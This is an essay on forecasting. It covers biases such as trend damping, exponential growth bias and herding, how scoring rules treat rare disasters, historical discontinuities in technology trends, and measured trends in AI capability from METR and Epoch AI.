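When people continue a graph by eye, their forecasts tend to fall below a rising trend line and above a falling one. Psychologists call this trend damping. The usual explanation is anchoring, in which people start from a number in front of them and adjust it too little. *Adaptive Anchoring Model* (Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues, 2017) describes a version in which the anchor is the average of recent values.

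Harvey and Reimers (2013), in *Trend Damping*, tested the anchoring explanation. Their first online experiment drew 793 sets of responses. Each participant saw 20 graphs of invented sales figures, with 50 points each, and clicked to forecast the next eight. Leaving out random noise, every curve followed

y = 50 + 300 × (x/50)^k

where y is the height in pixels, x is the period and k sets the steepness. All the curves reached 350 at the last data point. Eight periods later the flattest (k = 0.2) would be at 359 and the steepest (k = 2.25) at 469.

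Participants undershot steep curves but overshot shallow or flattening ones. Anchoring on the last point and adjusting too little cannot explain the overshooting, because it would make people undershoot every rising curve. Participants made both errors again in a further experiment in which each person saw only one series. Harvey and Reimers conclude that people carry an idea of normal growth from everyday experience and pull their forecasts towards it.

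Damping trends is often a good habit. Harvey and Reimers cite a 1985 comparison of 1,001 real series in which damping the trend improved longer-range statistical forecasts, and a later comparison of 3,003 series that confirmed the result. But someone who pulls every forecast towards normal growth will rarely forecast a collapse or explosive growth.

### Exponential growth bias

Sometimes the trend itself is the disaster, and forecasts that fall below it understate the harm. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to straighten exponential curves when judging them by intuition, produces such forecasts. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers describe a simple model from earlier experiments. If a series grows as e^(bx), people continue it roughly as e^(βbx), with β usually below 0.2. At β = 0.2, a person treats something that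 doubles every day as if it doubled every five days. After 15 days, the person expects an eightfold increase, but the actual increase is 32,768-fold.

Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, criticises a classic experiment from the mid-1970s, apparently the one behind this formula, as flawed. The exact β is therefore somewhat doubtful, but later studies with other designs also find the bias. Econlib (2009) quotes one on economic growth in which the right answer was 238.64 percent and about 90 percent of participants guessed too low. That answer matches growth of 5 percent a year for 25 years. Without compounding, the total would be 125 percent, so anyone who guessed less than that underestimated growth by more than a linear extrapolation would.

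*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments with Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. In the third, participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days, then estimated the number 15 days later. Those who worked it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173 percent higher than those who guessed it directly.

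The way data are presented also affects people's estimates. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, found that people underestimated growth less when they saw raw numbers instead of a graph. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, got much more accurate estimates from graphs with a logarithmic scale. Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to be enough to prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 83 to 91 percent of participants who estimated case numbers expected others to guess too low, and they guessed too low themselves.

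A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the data does not have this problem. Early in an epidemic, mechanical extrapolation can give more warning than intuition, but it will overshoot badly if nobody notices when growth slows.

### Herding

Professional forecasters can also watch one another's forecasts. Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, studied monthly forecasts of GDP growth for 1993 to 1996 in the United States, Britain and Japan. They estimated how much each firm's new forecast depended on its own last forecast and the previous group average. In Britain, the group average had a significant positive influence on 19 of 31 firms. One firm gave its own last forecast a weight of 0.41 and the group's a weight of 0.57. In the United States, the weights were 0.85 and 0.04. Gallo and colleagues call American imitation "quite strong", but there is little sign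 of it in those weights.

Copying can be sensible, because other forecasters may know something. But it can bury a warning. If one firm in a panel of 17 cuts its forecast by five points and nobody follows, the average falls by only 0.3 points. Agreement can also look like certainty. In the last month of forecasting for 1995, estimates of American growth ran from 2.6 to 3.4 percent, and the first official figure was 2.1. (The government changed its method of measuring growth that winter, which probably explains much of the gap.)

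Later evidence on herding is mixed. Clements (2014), in *Do US Macroeconomics Forecasters Exaggerate Their Differences?*, found that American forecasters tend to overstate their disagreements except at the shortest horizon, where they herd. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, examined forecasts of nine currencies up to 2024. One test pointed to herding in 86 percent of cases when it compared forecasts with the current average forecast, but in only 44 percent when it used the previous average, which forecasters could have seen. Other tests more often suggested that forecasters move away from the crowd. Forecasters who react to the same news with similar models will cluster without copying each other, so herding probably explains less than the clustering suggests.

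### Scoring a one percent risk

Feedback ought to correct these habits. A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. It is a proper score, which means forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe.

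Suppose a disaster has a true chance of 1 percent a year. One forecaster says 1 percent and another says 0.1 percent. If p is the true chance and q the forecast, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The first term is the same for both forecasters. The second is zero for the accurate forecaster, so understating the risk tenfold adds only 0.009², or 0.000081, per year to the other's penalty.

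The Brier score penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, a forecaster who says 1 percent gets a penalty of 0.0001 in a year without a disaster, and one who says 0.1 percent gets a penalty of 0.000001. The chance of 50 such years in a row is 0.99^50, or 61 percent, and in that case the forecaster who was wrong by a factor of ten has the better record.

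The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. In a disaster year, the penalties are 4.6 for a forecast of 1% and 6.9 for a forecast of 0.1%, a much wider gap than between the Brier penalties of 0.980 and 0.998. The logarithmic score still gives the lower forecast a smaller penalty in every quiet year.

| Years of forecasts | Chance the 0.1% forecaster leads: Brier | Chance the 0.1% forecaster leads: logarithmic |
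|---|---|---|
| 50 | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 37% |
| 200 | 40% | 13% |
| 400 | 24% | 9% |

The Brier figure rises between 100 and 200 years because, from year 182, a single disaster is no longer enough to put the accurate forecaster ahead. The accurate forecaster's expected lead takes about 2,000 years to reach twice its standard deviation with the Brier score, and about 1,100 with the logarithmic score. An employer who promotes people on their scores will usually promote the less accurate forecaster long before then.

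### The forecaster's dilemma

The public rarely scores forecasters every year. Instead, people ask who predicted a disaster after one has happened. Suppose disasters occur in 1 percent of years. In a disaster year, a forecaster who always gives a 99 percent chance of disaster gets a nearly perfect Brier penalty of 0.0001, while an accurate forecaster who always gives 1 percent gets 0.98. Over all years, the alarmist's average penalty is 0.97, compared with 0.0099 for the accurate forecaster.

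*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that the problem goes beyond such crude cases. In its simulation, each of 10,000 outcomes is the sum of a signal that forecasters can see and noise that they can't. The noise has twice the variance of the signal. The perfect forecaster reports the signal, a second forecaster always predicts zero, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the signal. The table gives their average squared errors.

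| Forecaster | All outcomes | Largest 5% of outcomes only |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always zero | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Even a perfect forecaster looks bad on extreme outcomes, because these usually combine signal with bad luck. When the outcome is 2, the signal averages only 0.67, so even the best possible forecasts look too low in hindsight. This dilemma disappears if the signal is strong and the noise is weak.

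In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people, and sentenced them to six years in prison. The scientists were acquitted in 2015. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that judging forecasters in this way, only after disasters, encourages them to exaggerate, since they are rewarded if one happens and not penalised if it doesn't. The count of missed recessions from 63 countries would have the same flaw if it did not also list false alarms.

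One safe approach is to group cases by forecast instead of outcome, for example by checking how often disaster followed a forecast of 20 percent. Another is to use a weighted score that evaluates only the probabilities given to extreme values, but does so in every case, including those where nothing extreme happened. When Lerch and colleagues used such a score, the extremist received a penalty of 0.575, the perfect forecaster 0.018, and the forecaster who always said zero 0.019. The score clearly identified the extremist as worse but barely separated the other two. In several of their tests, the ordinary logarithmic score distinguished good forecasts from bad ones at least as well as the weighted score did.

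### Tails that no score can see

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper score can reliably separate forecasts that assign different tail exponents to heavy-tailed disasters, even if forecasters report their whole probability distribution.

An example with the logarithmic score shows why. Suppose that the sizes of epidemics have a tail exponent of 2, and one forecaster says so. A second forecaster gives that same distribution a weight of 99.9 percent and gives the other 0.1 percent to a distribution with an exponent of 0.5. The heavier-tailed part dominates far enough into the tail, so the second forecast has an infinite mean. But it gives every outcome at least 99.9 percent of the probability density that the first does, so its penalty on any one epidemic can exceed the first's by at most −ln(0.999), or about 0.001. Over 72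 epidemics, the number on Cirillo and Taleb's list, the gap is at most about 0.07. Reducing the weight on the heavier-tailed part can make the gap as small as one likes, while the mean stays infinite.

No comparison of forecast scores could have settled whether deaths from epidemics have an infinite mean. Brehmer and Strokorb add that users usually care about less extreme quantities, such as the death toll that one epidemic in a hundred exceeds, and a score can assess forecasts of those. That assessment may still require data from a great many epidemics, and *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes the same difficulty for rare events in general.

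### Covid-19 in early 2020

Forecasting tournaments give people quick scores on many short-term questions, so their best performers should have unlearned some of these habits. Open Philanthropy explains that superforecasters were originally the most accurate 1 to 2 percent of participants in tournaments that the US government funded from 2011 to 2015. Researchers have since asked superforecasters about AI progress and human extinction.

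On 20 February 2020, a group of superforecasters gave a 3 percent chance that the World Health Organization would report more than 200,000 coronavirus cases a month later, according to the Winton Centre's *It's the ignorance, stupid*. Two weeks later they saw no reason to change their estimate. Eurasia Group's *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020) reports that they had raised it to 13 percent by 13 March. The count had passed 200,000 by 19 March.

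The commentary published with the March forecast included a linear projection. There were 125,288 cases on 12 March, about 7,000 more than the day before, and "at this rate" the total would reach about 190,000, though the commentary warned that growth could speed up. The increase that day was 5.9 percent, and eight more days of 5.9 percent growth would give about 198,000. The daily percentage was also rising, so 13 percent was low even for someone who only extended the trend. The February forecast is easier to excuse because most cases were then in China, where growth was slowing, and the flattening total hid faster growth elsewhere.

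The people who wrote the questions had similar expectations. Good Judgment Open's *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19)* (2020) opened on 21 February, and the correct answer for deaths by 1 June was "More than 5,500". The toll reached that level by 15 March. According to Good Judgment's *Will coronavirus cause a US recession in 2020*, superforecasters put the chance of a US recession, which did occur, at 18 percent in January and 36 percent in March.

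Some people did better. In Good Judgment Open's public question *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), the five most accurate of 831 participants beat the typical Brier score by 0.34 to 0.39, so they must have moved to the top answer well before most others. Infectious disease specialists also did fairly well at predicting the American death toll. In forecasts collected by McAndrew and Reich (2020) in March and April, they expected 150,000 to 250,000 deaths by the end of the year and thought nearly a million plausible. The actual toll was around 350,000. According to Penn Today's *Superforecasters are making eerily accurate predictions about COVID-19*, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who discovered superforecasters, told Time magazine that experts had been good at warning of the basic danger but perhaps slower to adapt later on. Tetlock has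 a commercial interest in this comparison because he co-founded Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, but his assessment seems believable.

### Ukraine in 2022

Forecasters did better before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) lists the site community's estimates of the chance of an invasion that year. The last column shows the Brier penalty for each forecast.

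| Date | Probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 35% | 0.42 |
| 18 January | 52% | 0.23 |
| 12 February | 65% | 0.12 |
| 19 February | 75% | 0.06 |
| 22 February | 89% | 0.01 |

Many commentators thought throughout that an invasion was unlikely. The crowd on another platform, now part of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, also finished at 89 percent on a question that required more than 50,000 Russian troops to enter. According to *Predicting a global catastrophe*, whose author was writing from memory, superforecasters did about as well but were a little slower. The same essay describes an acquaintance with an excellent record on Metaculus who lived in Russia, understood its politics well, and was confidently wrong until the day before the invasion.

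The Metaculus record is less impressive when scored. Its average penalty over the ten weeks was between 0.23 and 0.30, depending on how the forecast moved between the listed dates. A constant forecast of 50 percent would have received 0.25. The forecasters' achievement was to leave the baseline early, which they could do because Russia was visibly massing troops at the border. This break met most of the six conditions for predicting one.

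Predicting Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not help forecasters much in predicting its course. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) records that on 28 February forecasters gave Kyiv a 69 percent chance of falling by April. Two weeks later they had lowered this to 14 percent, and the city held. They still gave Russia a 70 percent chance of taking at least three of six large Ukrainian cities by June, but it took two.

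### Wars and epidemics as classes

Robert de Neufville, a superforecaster, argues in an essay for Metaculus that wars and pandemics are relatively predictable because they have occurred regularly throughout history. He gives no data, but the historical record partly supports the claim. Clauset's list of interstate wars fits a constant rate of one new war every 1.91 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one new war between any states in the next five years is 93 percent. Epidemics are harder to predict because their rate has varied ninefold, as Marani and colleagues found. The chance of at least one new epidemic in a year would be 33 percent at the lowest rate and 97 percent at the highest.

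Rates like these also make it easier to include severe events in a forecast. Using a rate of one pandemic of Covid-19's recorded intensity every 129 years, a forecaster in 2019 could have estimated a 7 or 8 percent chance of one in the following decade without knowing about the outbreak in Wuhan.

Grouping events also speeds up scoring. Someone who forecasts a hundred separate 1 percent annual risks will see about one disaster a year, so scoring them with the Brier score takes about 20 years instead of the 2,000 needed for a single risk. This works only if the risks are independent, but a large war or a financial crisis tends to set off several at once.

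Nuclear war between two armed powers has no such record. De Neufville suggests comparing it with conventional wars, which may escalate in similar ways, and accepting a very uncertain answer. Expertise may not improve that answer. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, experts had an advantage in forecasting whether Iran would get the bomb before 2022, but not in forecasting nuclear war.

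## How often technological trends break

Trend extrapolation has one of its strongest records in forecasting technology costs. The best-known technological trend is Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The costs of many other products, from plastics to solar panels, also fall by a fairly steady percentage each year, though usually a much smaller one.

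### Forecasting costs from old data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected costs and production figures for 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they fitted six forecasting rules to the data available by then and compared the forecasts with what happened. One rule was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Another was Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936 and in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles.

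Wright's law did only slightly better than the rule that cost falls exponentially with time, because production usually grows exponentially too. If cost falls as e^(−at) and cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), then t = ln x / g, and cost is proportional to x^(−a/g), which is Wright's law. A rule that used both time and cumulative production fitted the past well but forecast so badly that it was dropped from the final comparison.

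Checking a Moore's law forecast against a Wright's law forecast gives little warning of a break, because the two usually err in the same direction and by a similar amount, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017).

Forecast errors are large over long periods. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast that electricity from household solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they forecast 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The typical error is a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

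### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a version of Moore's law that starts from the latest cost instead of a fitted line. It treats every surprise as permanent, much as economists' corrections do after a break. The expected squared error, in logs, is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly noise, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from new surprises, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated slope. The table gives the typical error as a multiple of K.

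| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.7 |

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each from six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because one year's surprise tends to continue into the next. After they adjusted for this, the formula matched the errors well. Beyond 11 years, progress was slightly slower than the trends implied.

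The adjustment matters for unlikely outcomes. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their cost had been falling by about 10 percent a year. The adjustment raised the estimated chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 from about 1 percent to about 5 percent.

The method contains no model of structural breaks, but the forecast errors include the effects of any that occurred. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks in technology costs are neither large nor common enough to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence for extending a cost trend, with some reservations about the data:

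- They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved over their whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones to drop.
- Chemicals make up 39 of the remaining 53. Much of the chemical data comes from a 1972 book, so it stops just before the oil crisis of 1973.
- American milk alone accounts for about a fifth of the forecasts, because its record is 79 years long. Giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall picture, however.

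They also found little sign of heavy tails in the errors. But they estimated the noise from only five yearly changes, so their predicted distribution already allows for very large misses. It gives a 1.6 percent chance of an error more than four times the distribution's scale, compared with about 1 in 16,000 for a bell curve. This could make heavy-tailed shocks hard to notice.

The method also fails when a catastrophe occurs. The unadjusted version, applied to air travel from 2011 to 2019, gives a 95 percent interval of about 4.6 to 4.9 billion passengers for 2020, nearly the same as the fitted line gave.

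### Trends against experts

There is less evidence that trends beat expert opinion. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* forecast new technologies poorly, and suggests that following rapid improvements in components such as computer chips might work better. This suggestion is plausible, but it does not come from a direct comparison of the two methods.

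Extrapolation can also do badly where experts are cautious. Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar power and found that it could supply 20 percent of energy consumption by 2027. An optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels generating 16 percent of electricity in 2050. Solar power supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only part of energy use, so the extrapolation was far too high. The agency's figure may well prove too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and they recommend using extrapolation alongside expert forecasts.

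### Measuring a jump in years

Cost records show how well trends hold on average, but a forecaster may care more about the rare jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, searched for such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020).

The group measures the size of a discontinuity in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology is at 600 units and has been improving by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

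That is just short of the 100-year minimum for what AI Impacts calls a large discontinuity. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judged that the new value clearly departed from an established trend. When a record is noisy or sparse, a point can be a century ahead of the best-fitting curve even when nothing remarkable happened.

The researchers examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust discontinuity in 12 of them. Ten events caused these discontinuities, and some events affected more than one trend. On average, 1.4 percent of new data points in a trend were large, robust discontinuities, and these jumps accounted for 14 percent of all progress. The table compares some of these jumps with famous developments that produced no large jump.

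| Development | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| A new superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
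| Best chess program, 2008 | Playing strength | 4 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Share of images mislabelled | Under 10 |
| Penicillin | American deaths from syphilis | Under 10 |

The AlexNet result is weak evidence of smooth progress. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* reports that the neural network AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent of images in an annual competition in which every other program had mislabelled at least 25 percent. The competition had only two earlier years of results, so there was hardly a trend to break.

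Measuring in years also makes jumps look larger where earlier progress was slow. If the technology in the example had been improving by 20 units a year instead of 2, the same rise to 800 would have been a five-year discontinuity. A hundred-year jump is a 2.7-fold increase for a technology that improves by 1 percent a year, but a more than 13,000-fold increase for one that improves by 10 percent. A very disruptive jump in a fast-moving field such as computing could therefore fall below the ten-year threshold.

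### Where the jumps came from

Several jumps came when a steadily improving technology first became able to compete. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of aircraft. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If the plane had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But planes lacked the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners.

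The jump to missiles had to be even larger, because an unpowered projectile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Record crossing speeds alone gave no warning of either jump, but someone who also followed the speed and range of planes and rockets could have expected both, though perhaps not their dates.

Jumps often came with lasting changes in growth. Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. The highest known superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year around and after it. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should consider that progress may also be faster afterward.

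The Egyptian pyramids are one exception. They raised the record for the tallest structure from 13 metres to 146.5 metres, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

### Jumps that depend on the curve

To calculate a discontinuity, researchers must first decide what the earlier trend was. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the group assumed linear or exponential growth unless the data clearly had another shape, and favoured exponential growth in doubtful cases.

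British warships show how much this choice can matter. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the cargo capacity of the largest warships has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years between 1701 and 1867 if the trend is linear at first and then exponential. The largest is 77 years, for the iron-hulled *Warrior* of 1860. All eleven disappear if the trend is a hyperbola of the form

size = 1 / (c × year + d)^(1/3)

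where c is negative. The expression in brackets shrinks steadily, so size grows faster and faster and becomes infinite when the expression reaches zero, in about 1869. This also limits the possible size of a jump. Since the curve allows a ship of any size by 1869, no ship launched in 1860 can be more than about nine years early. The *Great Eastern*, a civilian giant launched in 1858, falls from about 400 years ahead of the trend to 11 or 13.

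The hyperbola fits the old data well, but it would have been a terrible forecast, because nobody built a ship longer than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years. A curve that removes a discontinuity in hindsight but forecasts badly only moves the failure to a later date.

The estimated size of a break in around-the-world travel times also depends on the model used. *Discontinuous Progress* reports a discontinuity from a 1931 flight of 11 years under one model and 40.5 years under another.

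### Jumps that depend on the measure

Whether a trend appears to break can depend more on the choice of measure than on the choice of curve. In AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the jump in energy per kilogram equals more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, under different assumptions about the earlier trend. But nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper per unit of explosive energy. Building one more early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,400 for TNT itself. Including the cost of the development programme raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a sudden gain in cost-effectiveness.

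A technology can also affect people abruptly even when its measured performance improves smoothly. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match that drew heavy press attention. Yet AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds no jump equal to even five years of progress in the ratings of the best programs between 1984 and 2018. Programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level to a rating above any human's, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

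The ratings rose by about 43 points a year over that period. At that rate, a program takes about nine years to go from 200 points below an opponent, where it can expect to score 24 percent, to 200 points above, where it can expect to score 76 percent. An employer or an army that cares only about who wins will experience this steady improvement as a sudden change.

A commenter on Nuño Sempere's essay *A prior for technological discontinuities* made a broader version of this objection, arguing that the coronavirus pandemic was also continuous by the standards of such investigations, because case numbers followed a smooth curve. This is a good reason to forecast effects separately from the measure. It is a weaker objection to using trends, since someone who extended the curve for chess ratings would have had more warning than someone who ignored it.

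### A fair base rate

AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities. From about ninety suggestions, it investigated those that looked promising and had usable data. It therefore describes its rates of discontinuity as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Some of its records are short and may have missed jumps, but the selection probably affects the rates more.

Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and judging each one, mostly from its Wikipedia article. Twelve seemed to have had a big discontinuity. Sempere assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' test for a large and robust one. That gives 4 out of 50, or 8 percent, compared with AI Impacts' 32 percent. The assumption has a little support, because AI Impacts had studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three.

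| Source | Trends or technologies with a large, robust jump | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, selected trends | 32% | 0.1% |
| Sempere, Wikipedia list | About 8% | 0.1% |

The yearly rates agree partly by coincidence. AI Impacts' figure covers some very long records, but most of the jumps it found came after 1800. Seven of its 14 large, robust discontinuities happened in the twentieth century. Spread over 38 trends, that is about 2 percent per trend per decade, or somewhat more because some records don't cover the whole century. Sempere's estimate, by comparison, implies about 1 percent per decade.

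A forecaster who knows nothing else about a technological trend could reasonably start with a 1 or 2 percent chance per decade of a jump worth a century of progress. The figure of 1.4 percent per data point is less suitable, because many of the records behind it are years apart. For a measure with new results every month, it would imply a 16 percent chance of such a jump every year.

Forecasters should assign a higher initial probability of a large discontinuity to a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, than to the product's overall performance. AI Impacts found large discontinuities in 11 of 16 product features but in none of 6 measures of product performance, though six trends are too few to show that the true rate is low. Smaller jumps and changes of slope are more common, and forecasters should allow for them separately.

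People have drawn different estimates for AI from the same history. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds no convincing reason to think a large jump around the arrival of human-level AI is more likely than the "extremely low base rate" for all technologies suggests. Sempere raised the estimate for AI from about 10 percent to 30 percent, but admitted that the adjustment was unprincipled. If a jump is coming at all, Sempere put its chance at perhaps 2 percent a year. Measurements of AI capability since 2023 test the question more directly than either estimate.

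## Breaks in measured AI capability trends

People who forecast AI by extending a trend mostly use measurements from two organisations. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Both trends seem to have steepened in 2024, and another break may have followed in late 2025.

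### From human task times to a doubling time

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count 228 tasks. METR uses an expert's estimate for the 29 percent that have no usable human timing. An AI system then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

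For each system, METR fits a logistic curve:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = c − k × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time, c reflects the system's ability, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. If k is 0.5, each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by 39 percent, and a system with a 50 percent horizon of five hours has an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes.

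AI systems usually finish these tasks much faster than people do, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a system can work alone. It also hides large differences between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

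Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each system's horizon against the system's release date and fits a straight line. In March 2025, it first reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it replaced its 170 tasks with the present 228 (METR, 2026).

| Systems included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
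|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The new figure for the whole period still uses old estimates for the earliest systems.)

Recent systems improved faster on both sets of tasks, but changing the tasks also steepened the measured trend. The change lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. A forecaster could easily mistake this effect for faster AI progress.

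### Combining benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sat different exams. In the version that Epoch AI uses for mathematics tests, the chance of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(A − D)))

where A is the model's ability, D is the question's difficulty, and s is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With s = 1, a model one unit above a question's difficulty answers correctly 73 percent of the time. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together. Two models that took different tests can therefore share a scale, as long as other models link the tests.

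Combining tests makes the index less likely to stop rising when models master one of them. But its points have no natural meaning, unlike hours of human work.

### Epoch AI's test for a break

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, looked for a change of pace in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning coding. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure:

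- a single straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem in steps before answering) and one for all others
- a line that could bend at a date chosen by the software
- five curves that steepen gradually, including a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date

To compare the curves, they tested how well each one predicted data it had not been fitted to. For the ECI, they first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how well it predicted the next six months. Then they added one more data point and repeated the process. They scored only the predictions, so a flexible curve got no credit for fitting past data closely.

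On the first three measures, separate lines for reasoning and other models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast. However, several of the gradually steepening curves predicted almost as well, so the test is strong evidence that progress sped up but weaker evidence that it did so abruptly.

The best curve also relied on hindsight. OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, so nobody had data for the second line before then. The researchers knew which distinction had turned out to matter, much as Katz knew the date of the pandemic when modelling Airbnb bookings. Other changes came within the same few months, including more computing power spent on each answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. The difference labelled "reasoning" may reflect any of these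 changes.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and AI companies have not focused on these conditions in training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test for acceleration could have missed a break. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress in other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

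### Errors in the human times

Part of the apparent break in METR's data could come from how METR measures difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best systems crossed this range between 2023 and early 2025, so steady improvement would have looked like a burst.

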